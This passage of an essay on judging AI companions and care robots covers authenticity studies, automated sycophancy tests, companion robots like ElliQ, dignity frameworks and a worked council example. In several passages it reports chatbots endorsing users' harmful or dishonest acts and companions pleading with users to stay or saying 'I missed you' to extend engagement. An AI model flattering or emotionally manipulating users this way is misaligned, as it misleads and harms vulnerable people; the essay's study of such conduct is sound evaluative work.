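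The paper's subtitle says that AI use "reduces" authenticity, which goes beyond the evidence because the participants chose when to use AI. Someone might write her father's eulogy alone and use a chatbot for a school fair poster, but she would have felt more herself writing the eulogy whatever tools she used. Two details fit this explanation. If AI had a strong effect, people who said it had played a larger part in the work should have felt much less authentic, but they felt only slightly less so (a correlation of −0.13). Also, 59 of the works made without AI were crafts or hobby projects, compared with 25 of those made with it.

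Carson and colleagues think people feel less authentic when they work with AI because they put less love into the work. Their evidence is that people who felt they had put less love into the AI-assisted work also felt less authentic. The third study tried to test this explanation by prompting people to focus on either the passionate or the routine side of a work they had made alone. The prompts did not clearly change how much love people saw in the work, so the study could not show whether love affects how authentic people feel.

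The researchers avoided assigning people to use AI because they doubted that anyone would care enough about a task set in a laboratory. An experiment could avoid this problem by asking participants to each name two projects that they care about equally and plan to finish anyway. A coin toss could decide which project they do with AI, and they would rate both when they finished and again some months later.

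Users can also feel authentic without being so. The Claude users who wrote "it wasn't me" noticed that a message did not express what they thought. Others may have felt sincere while sending messages that misrepresented them just as badly.

### Testing the chatbot instead of the user

A company may change its model before an experiment on people is finished. Automated tests are quicker, because a researcher can feed a chatbot thousands of prompts and have another model code the replies. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 chatbots this way. Among replies that took a side, they measured the share that endorsed what the user had done. On 2,000 posts where Reddit users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the chatbots endorsed the writer 51 percent of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or irresponsible acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work,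 they endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores possible replies by how much people would probably like them. To test one such model, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts, such as requests for a moral verdict, that invited a disempowering reply, and generated 32 replies to each. The replies that the preference model scored highest were about as disempowering as the rest, although its training had aimed at honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The model used to judge whether replies were disempowering was noisy, and sometimes classified replies differently when there was no apparent difference between them.

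Tests like these could check many more of critics' claims about companions. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, list 18 traits that might do harm. One is the lack of a natural end to the relationship, and they cite reports of companions saying they are hurt by or afraid of a user leaving. A tester could write 500 messages in which a user says she is deleting her account, send them to several companions, and count the replies that plead with her to stay.

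That count would measure what the companion does but not how it affects the people who use it. Fang and colleagues measured both in their trial of ChatGPT, using a model to code the chatbot's messages. Text was the kindest version by this coding, with empathetic replies in 47 percent of messages and reminders of the value of human relationships in 23 percent. The expressive voice ignored users' boundaries in 14 percent of messages, compared with 3 percent for text. Yet people who used text ended up more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who spent the same time with either voice, the opposite of what an evaluator would have expected from the automated scores alone.

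Some complaints can be established from the companion's conduct alone. If a company knowingly lets its companion beg people not to leave, it may wrong even users who are unmoved and delete the app, and the number of pleading replies is direct evidence of what the company did. Showing that the pleading leaves users worse off requires a trial that changes only that behaviour and follows the users over time. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing a person's life with how it would have gone without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. The trial would therefore need three groups: people whose companion pleads, people whose companion says goodbye, and people with no companion.

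## How should an evaluator weigh a harm that the user denies?

Even a well-run trial can produce conflicting results. People may like a companion robot and feel less lonely with it, while some of them also see less of their families or believe that the robot loves them. If those users say nothing is wrong, someone still has to decide whether the deployment should continue. Several official procedures already list dignity or related concerns among the factors assessors should consider, but they offer little guidance on how heavily to weigh them.

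### Procedures that already ask about dignity

Manzeschke, Weber and colleagues developed MEESTAR, a German model for judging assistive technology for older people. Their *Ethische Fragen im Bereich Altersgerechter Assistenzsysteme* (2013) recommends using it in workshops where participants discuss a concrete case. Participants consider seven topics (care, self-determination, safety, justice, privacy, participation and self-image) for the individual, the organisation and society. They rate every problem they find on a four-step scale from completely harmless to something people should oppose on ethical grounds.

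Dignity is not one of the seven topics, but lost visits would come under participation. Workshop participants rely on their own judgement and don't have to measure anything, so they could rate a robot's effect on participation as harmless without knowing that users had lost an hour of company a week. An evaluator could prevent this by bringing diaries of visits. She should also hold the workshop more than once, because Manzeschke and colleagues warn that a helpful arrangement can become a burden over time.

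Health services use health technology assessment to decide whether a treatment or device is worth paying for. European agencies share a template for these assessments, the HTA Core Model, whose ethics section includes a question about whether the technology affects human dignity. Assessors usually answer it from published research, consultation and argument. The template does not specify how to weigh the answer against clinical benefit or cost, so a report can describe an offence to dignity in one chapter and recommend the product in another without connecting the two.

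The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is a non-binding guide to assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The first of its 17 areas of concern is physical and mental integrity and human dignity, and the examples include systems that dehumanise, objectify or manipulate people. For each possible harm, assessors estimate how serious it is, how many people it affects and for how long, whether it is reversible, and how likely it is.

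None of these estimates requires a complaint from the person affected, so the method suits unreported harms better than a satisfaction survey does. The question about undoing the harm is especially useful for loss of companionship. A son who has stopped visiting can start again next week, but an 86-year-old friend may die before anybody notices that the friendship has lapsed. The guide leaves assessors to decide how to combine the estimates, and they still have to judge how serious a loss is when the person who suffered it says it does not matter.

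HUDERIA also has assessors decide early whether to use the system at all. They ask whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and whether its use is incompatible with respect for human rights. A system could do far more good than harm and still be incompatible with respect for human rights.

The EU's AI Act goes further by making an assessment compulsory for some deployers. *Article 27* requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk AI system. According to *Recital 96*, the deployer should describe how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they face, and what it will do if those harms occur. The deployer could also involve representatives of the people affected. Complaint handling is one suggested safeguard, but it will not help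 a user who does not know she has anything to complain about.

This duty does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed them (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). In the amended text, which the European Union published in July 2026, the rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including this assessment, start on 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use.

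The amendment also lets deployers refer to parts of a data protection assessment they have already done. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper by digital-rights groups, warns that some may use this to skip the wider assessment. A deployer that did so for a companion robot would check carefully who can hear the recordings but not whether anyone still visits the user.

The duty may not apply to most companion robots. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system is high-risk only if it falls under certain product-safety laws or has a use listed in Annex III. That list covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and essential services, according to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. Companionship and the care of older people are not separate areas. However, heise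 online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the draft treats smartwatches as high-risk if they detect feelings while tracking data such as heart rate. A companion robot might therefore need an assessment if it inferred sadness from its owner's voice, but might not if it only told her every evening that it loved her.

### What a developer promises

Where the law requires little, an evaluator may have to start from the developer's own standard. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces and analyses the published code of ethics of Intuition Robotics, which makes the tabletop robot ElliQ. The paper discloses that two of its seven authors work for the company, including its chief executive, Dor Skuler. Because the paper is a close reading of the company's documents, it is good evidence of what the company has promised but no evidence of whether ElliQ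 behaves that way.

The promises are more specific than most, and an evaluator could check several of them.

| Promise | What an evaluator could check | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ElliQ never pretends to be human | Its answers when users, including confused ones, ask what it is | Whether it may say that it missed someone |
| It supports human relationships and does not replace them | Hours of human company among users and among similar people without ElliQ | How large a loss would break the promise |
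| It limits its daily overtures to the user | Logs of how often it starts a conversation | What the limit is, and how often users start conversations themselves |
| The company never exploits the relationship to sell more products | What ElliQ recommends, and what the company earns from it | Whether the company may use a user's attachment to keep her subscribed |

The code also has a principle called "Etiquette and Dignity", but it mainly concerns privacy. For example, ElliQ should not discuss a user's medication in front of a guest. This is a matter of dignity, and Killmister would agree, since most people care who hears about their health. But an evaluator who looked only under that heading would miss the complaints about false belief and lost company, which other parts of the code address.

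Dor Skuler, co-founder of ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, has written that the company preferred a code to an internal "ethics police" that approves every feature. A code may influence engineers' daily choices more than a committee would, but it leaves the company to judge its own compliance. Buyers can demand evidence of compliance. Washington State, for example, began paying for ElliQ in 2026 through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. It can therefore put financial pressure on the company in a way that users who don't pay for the robot cannot. The state could write the code's promises into its contract, set a measurable target for each, and ask for the logs to check whether the company meets them.

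### Three ways to count dignity

Suppose an evaluator has good evidence that a deployment offends dignity but also does people good. She could give dignity a weight and add it to the other harms and benefits. She could set a minimum level of dignity that every user must have, and compare benefits only once everyone has it. Or she could rule out some conduct, however much good it does.

An evaluator can treat dignity as a weighted item by scoring each effect of the deployment, multiplying the scores by weights, and adding them up. This makes trade-offs visible. Almost everyone accepts some loss of dignity for a large enough benefit, as patients do when they put on a hospital gown, and a weighted score can represent that.

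Critics usually object that the weights are arbitrary. Nobody knows how large a drop in a loneliness score would offset an hour of unnoticed deception, and an evaluator who wants to approve a robot can pick a weight that justifies doing so. Defenders reply that leaving dignity out does not avoid the problem, because it amounts to choosing a weight of zero.

Leaving dignity out of a sum gives it a weight of zero, but this does not show that the weight should be above zero. A hedonist can defend a weight of zero for a deception that never affects how anyone feels. An evaluator can also leave dignity out of the sum and protect it with a minimum or a constraint instead. The argument therefore works only against someone who leaves dignity out, decides by the total, and claims to have taken no position.

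An arbitrary weight also does less damage if the evaluator reports how high it would have to be to change the verdict. If only a huge weight would change it, people who disagree about the weight can still agree on what to do. Public preference surveys, like those used for some care questionnaires, can narrow the range of weights, though they show the trade-offs people would make and not necessarily the ones they should make.

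A more serious problem is that adding up benefits and harms lets many small benefits outweigh a grave wrong to one person. If a robot humiliates one person and slightly cheers up 199 others, the total may be positive, and it will always be positive if the group is large enough.

An evaluator can treat dignity as a minimum that a deployment must meet for every user. This rule protects individuals because the evaluator checks each user separately. It suits the capability approach, in which a government owes everyone certain opportunities up to some level. The evaluator also doesn't have to decide how much relief from loneliness would make up for a loss of dignity.

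But somebody has to choose the minimum, and that choice can be as arbitrary as the choice of a weight. If the minimum is three hours of human company a week, a woman who drops from ten hours to three has no claim, while a woman who drops from three hours to two and three-quarters does. Meeting the minimum for a few people can also be very expensive, which leaves less money for others who are only slightly better off. A minimum works best alongside another method that counts losses above it.

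Treating dignity as a constraint means limiting what the operator may do, rather than setting a minimum for how users end up. One such constraint is "Do not make users believe that the robot loves them." An operator who breaks it has acted wrongly even if every user is delighted, and cannot make up for it by reducing loneliness further. This approach fits complaints that don't depend on welfare, such as a complaint that a company used someone without her consent.

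The law already contains constraints of this kind. From 2 December 2026, the European Union's amended AI Act bans using AI to make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The ban applies even if the person never suffers or finds out, and it has no exception for images that many people enjoy.

Constraints are easiest to defend when the conduct is clearly defined and the operator can avoid it. They are harder to defend when they forbid outcomes. No operator can guarantee that none of 200 users will come to think that a robot likes them, so a rule against the belief itself would ban every companion robot. Even a rule about conduct can be harsh. A carer who tells a terrified man with dementia that the robot is keeping him company breaks a strict rule against pretence, but it is hard to believe that she should have left him terrified. Defenders of constraints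 can allow exceptions for emergencies, but each exception brings back some of the weighing that the constraint was meant to exclude.

### One programme, three verdicts

Suppose a council gives companion robots to 200 older people who live alone. It chose them at random from 400 applicants, and the other 200 serve as controls while they wait. After six months:

- 180 of the 200 users (90 percent) are satisfied.
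- Loneliness has fallen by about three points more than among the controls on a scale from 20 to 80, roughly the size of the effect in the Tokyo trial.
- Users have 1.4 hours less human company a week than the controls.
- 30 users (15 percent) believe in earnest that the robot cares for them.

Only 20 users are dissatisfied, so at least 10 of the 30 who hold the false belief are satisfied. A satisfaction survey would count these users as successes.

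Together, the users lose 280 hours of company a week. If an hour of visiting costs the council £20, replacing the hours an average user has lost would cost £1,456 a year, though a paid visitor is a poor replacement for a son. A robot that costs £1,200 a year would then have a hidden cost larger than its price.

*Weighting.* Let the average fall in loneliness be worth 10 units of value to a user. Let h be the value of an hour of lost company, and b the badness of one user's false belief. The average net benefit per user is:

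Net benefit = 10 − 1.4h − 0.15b

An evaluator risks counting the same loss twice. If a woman misses her visitors, her loneliness score already reflects that, so h should include only what the score leaves out. A hedonist who trusts the loneliness score to capture every feeling that matters would set both h and b to zero. The table shows how bad a false belief would have to be to cancel the benefit at other values of h.

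| Value of an hour of lost company (h) | Net benefit before counting false beliefs | False belief cancels the benefit if b reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 67 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 29 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 8 | −1.2 | Already cancelled |

If an hour of company is worth 4 units, the programme fails only if one person's false belief does nearly three times as much harm as an average user's relief from loneliness does good. Few people would rate the harm that high. But if an hour is worth more than about 7 units, the programme fails even if false beliefs are given no weight. The council should therefore spend more time debating lost company than deception, which it could not have seen from the headline figures alone.

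Suppose the council has decided that everyone in the programme should be able to have a minimum of three hours of human company a week. The diaries show 24 users below three hours, compared with 10 of the controls, so the robots probably account for about 14 of the 24. The council should still offer visits to all 24, because it owes them that minimum whatever caused the shortfall, and it owes the 10 controls the same. If the 24 users are short by an average of an hour and a half each, their visits would take 36 hours a week and cost about £37,000 a year, compared with £240,000 for the robots. The programme can continue once the council has made the offer, even if some people turn it down.

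The council is also constrained by its promise not to lead users to think that the robot cares for them, unless they have agreed to the pretence. Whether it has kept this promise depends on where the 30 users got the idea. Suppose the logs show that the robot says "I missed you" whenever someone comes home, and the supplier's records show that the supplier kept the line because people then talked for longer. The council must have the line removed, however many users enjoy it. If the supplier refuses, the council must end the programme, even though it would pass the weighted test.

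If the logs instead show that the robot tells everyone plainly that it has no feelings, the council has not broken the constraint, and the 30 users are mistaken. The council should still correct them gently, because knowingly leaving a false belief in place to keep people happy is close to deceiving them.

| Rule | Verdict on the programme | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted item | Continue, unless an hour of company is worth more than about 7 units or false beliefs are very bad | The weights |
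| Minimum | Continue after offering visits to the 24 users | Where the council sets the minimum |
| Constraint | Remove the line, or end the programme | What the robot says and why |

### Changing the design before choosing a rule

The verdicts conflict partly because the council has treated the robot's design and the arrangements around it as fixed. It could try changing them first. The robot could greet people with "Welcome home", and answer honestly when they ask whether it missed them. It could suggest ringing a friend, as ElliQ's makers say theirs does, and stay quiet when a guest is there. When the robot arrives, the council could tell families that it does not replace a visit. The council could also offer a regular visitor to everyone who has less than three hours of company.

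Suppose the council tries all of this and the honest robot turns out to be a little less comforting. The loneliness benefit falls from 10 units to 8, but users now have only 0.3 hours less company than the controls, and 4 percent believe that the robot cares for them. The net benefit becomes:

Net benefit = 8 − 0.3h − 0.04b

The redesigned programme satisfies the minimum and the constraint. It also scores higher than the original on the weighted rule, unless 1.1h + 0.11b is less than 2. Someone who gives no weight to false beliefs would prefer the new version as long as an hour of company is worth more than about 1.8 units. Only people who give very little weight to both company and false beliefs would keep the old one. A strict hedonist would, and she could fairly complain that the council has given up some real comfort to avoid losses that nobody feels. The council would also have to find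 the money for the visits, perhaps by buying fewer robots.

Making the changes one at a time would be better still. If half the robots stopped saying "I missed you" and loneliness stayed just as low, the deception wasn't reducing loneliness, and nobody would have a reason to defend it. If loneliness went back up, the comfort depended on the deception, and the council would have to weigh one against the other.

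Redesign cannot resolve every conflict. A man with dementia may be calm only because he thinks the robot is fond of him, and he may forget every explanation within minutes. An evaluator who weighs harms against benefits would probably not intervene. One who applies a constraint would stop the robot from encouraging the belief, but she would not need to have anyone correct him repeatedly, since that would distress him and he would not retain the correction.

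### Who should decide?

The woman with the robot should decide whether it stays in her kitchen. She should not decide alone whether the council buys robots or pays for visits, because that also affects other people's care. Neither she nor the council can normally decide what the manufacturer has the robot say to all its customers. That is a matter for regulators and for buyers large enough to insist on a contract.

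An evaluator has a smaller role than any of these. She can establish how much company people have lost and what they believe, then explain which rule she used to reach her recommendation and what she would have recommended under the others. If she reports only that the robot "passed", she makes a moral decision for the council without telling them.

Under both HUDERIA and the AI Act, the organisation that uses a system may do its own assessment. A council that has just spent £240,000 on robots has a motive to find them harmless, so someone outside the council should at least collect the diaries and ask users what they believe.

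LeadingAge, an American association of care providers, advises its members to start with a small group, involve care staff and families, and be willing to stop if an AI companion does not help. The council should decide in advance what would make it stop, such as a loss of more than an hour of company a week. By the end of the first year, 200 people may be attached to their robots. Ending the programme would then cause visible harm, which alone can make a large programme hard to cancel.

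### What consent can and cannot settle

A user's informed consent removes most complaints about how the council or the manufacturer treated her. She can even consent to an illusion. The manufacturer could turn off "I missed you" by default and let users turn it on after a plain explanation that the robot does not miss anyone. Some people would like that, and a constraint against deceiving users gives no reason to refuse them.

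A user's consent covers only what she understood when she gave it. A woman who accepted a robot in March as a sort of talking clock may have come to depend on it by September, so the council should ask her again. Her daughter's agreement is no substitute for hers. Intuition Robotics follows a sensible rule. According to Berlinger and colleagues, when a carer suggests a goal for a user, the company's robot, ElliQ, presents it to her and promotes it only if she agrees.

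She also cannot consent on behalf of other people. If carers spend their afternoons looking after her robot, the resident next door loses time with them without having agreed to it. Accepting a robot does not release the council from what it owes her, either. She may have accepted it without knowing that the council would cut her visits once she had it, and even if she knew, she may have agreed only because she thought the decision was final.

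Finally, the user's consent does not settle whether her life is going well, since an objective-list theorist could think she is missing something valuable however freely she chose. An evaluator who takes that view should report it separately from any claim that interfering is permissible.

### When should a refusal of protection prevail?

Most ways of protecting a user do not override her wishes. She can still keep the robot if someone offers her a visitor, explains how the robot works, or removes a manipulative line from its script. The difficult cases are those in which she has heard the explanation, turned down the visitor, and asked everyone to stop worrying about her.

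A user's denial that a care robot harms her should prevail if four conditions hold. She understands the fact that worries the evaluator and can state it in her own words. She has had a real alternative, such as the offer of a regular visitor, which also tests whether she has merely adapted to her situation. She can change her mind later without losing the robot or the rest of her care. The loss, if there is one, falls mainly on her.

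The case for taking away an AI companion that a woman talks to every day is far weaker than the case for seat belt laws, even for someone who is confident that the companion causes her a real loss. Governments often protect people who don't want protection, and drivers must wear seat belts whether or not they agree. But a seat belt is a minor inconvenience, and it may save the driver from death, which she would almost certainly regard as a harm. Giving up the companion would be a large sacrifice for the woman, and it would protect her from a loss that philosophers disagree about and that she has considered and denies.

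If one of the four conditions fails, the evaluator should try to fix it before considering removing the robot. A user who does not know that the robot feels nothing should be told, and a user who has had no alternative to the robot should be offered one. If the company has made it hard to leave, for instance by deleting years of conversations when a user cancels, it should let her keep a copy.

The same reasoning applies to smaller protections. Berlinger and colleagues write that ElliQ will remind users that it is a robot, especially if they seem confused, while the user's wishes also govern every interaction under the company's code. A woman who knows what ElliQ is might find the reminders patronising and ask it to stop. It should stop, because she already knows what the reminders would tell her. A confused man who makes the same request may not know what he is turning down. His carers should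 look at what he said he wanted when he could still think it through, watch how he reacts now, and ask someone who does not work for the supplier to help them decide.

People who want to protect a user must respect her refusal, but no one else may treat it as permission. Suppose the 84-year-old woman knows that her robot does not miss her, tries a Tuesday visitor for three months, and then says she would rather have the afternoon to herself. The evaluator may still think she has lost something, and can say so in the report. The council should leave the robot where it is, keep the visit available in case she wants it back, and not use her contentment as a reason to offer the next person fewer visits.
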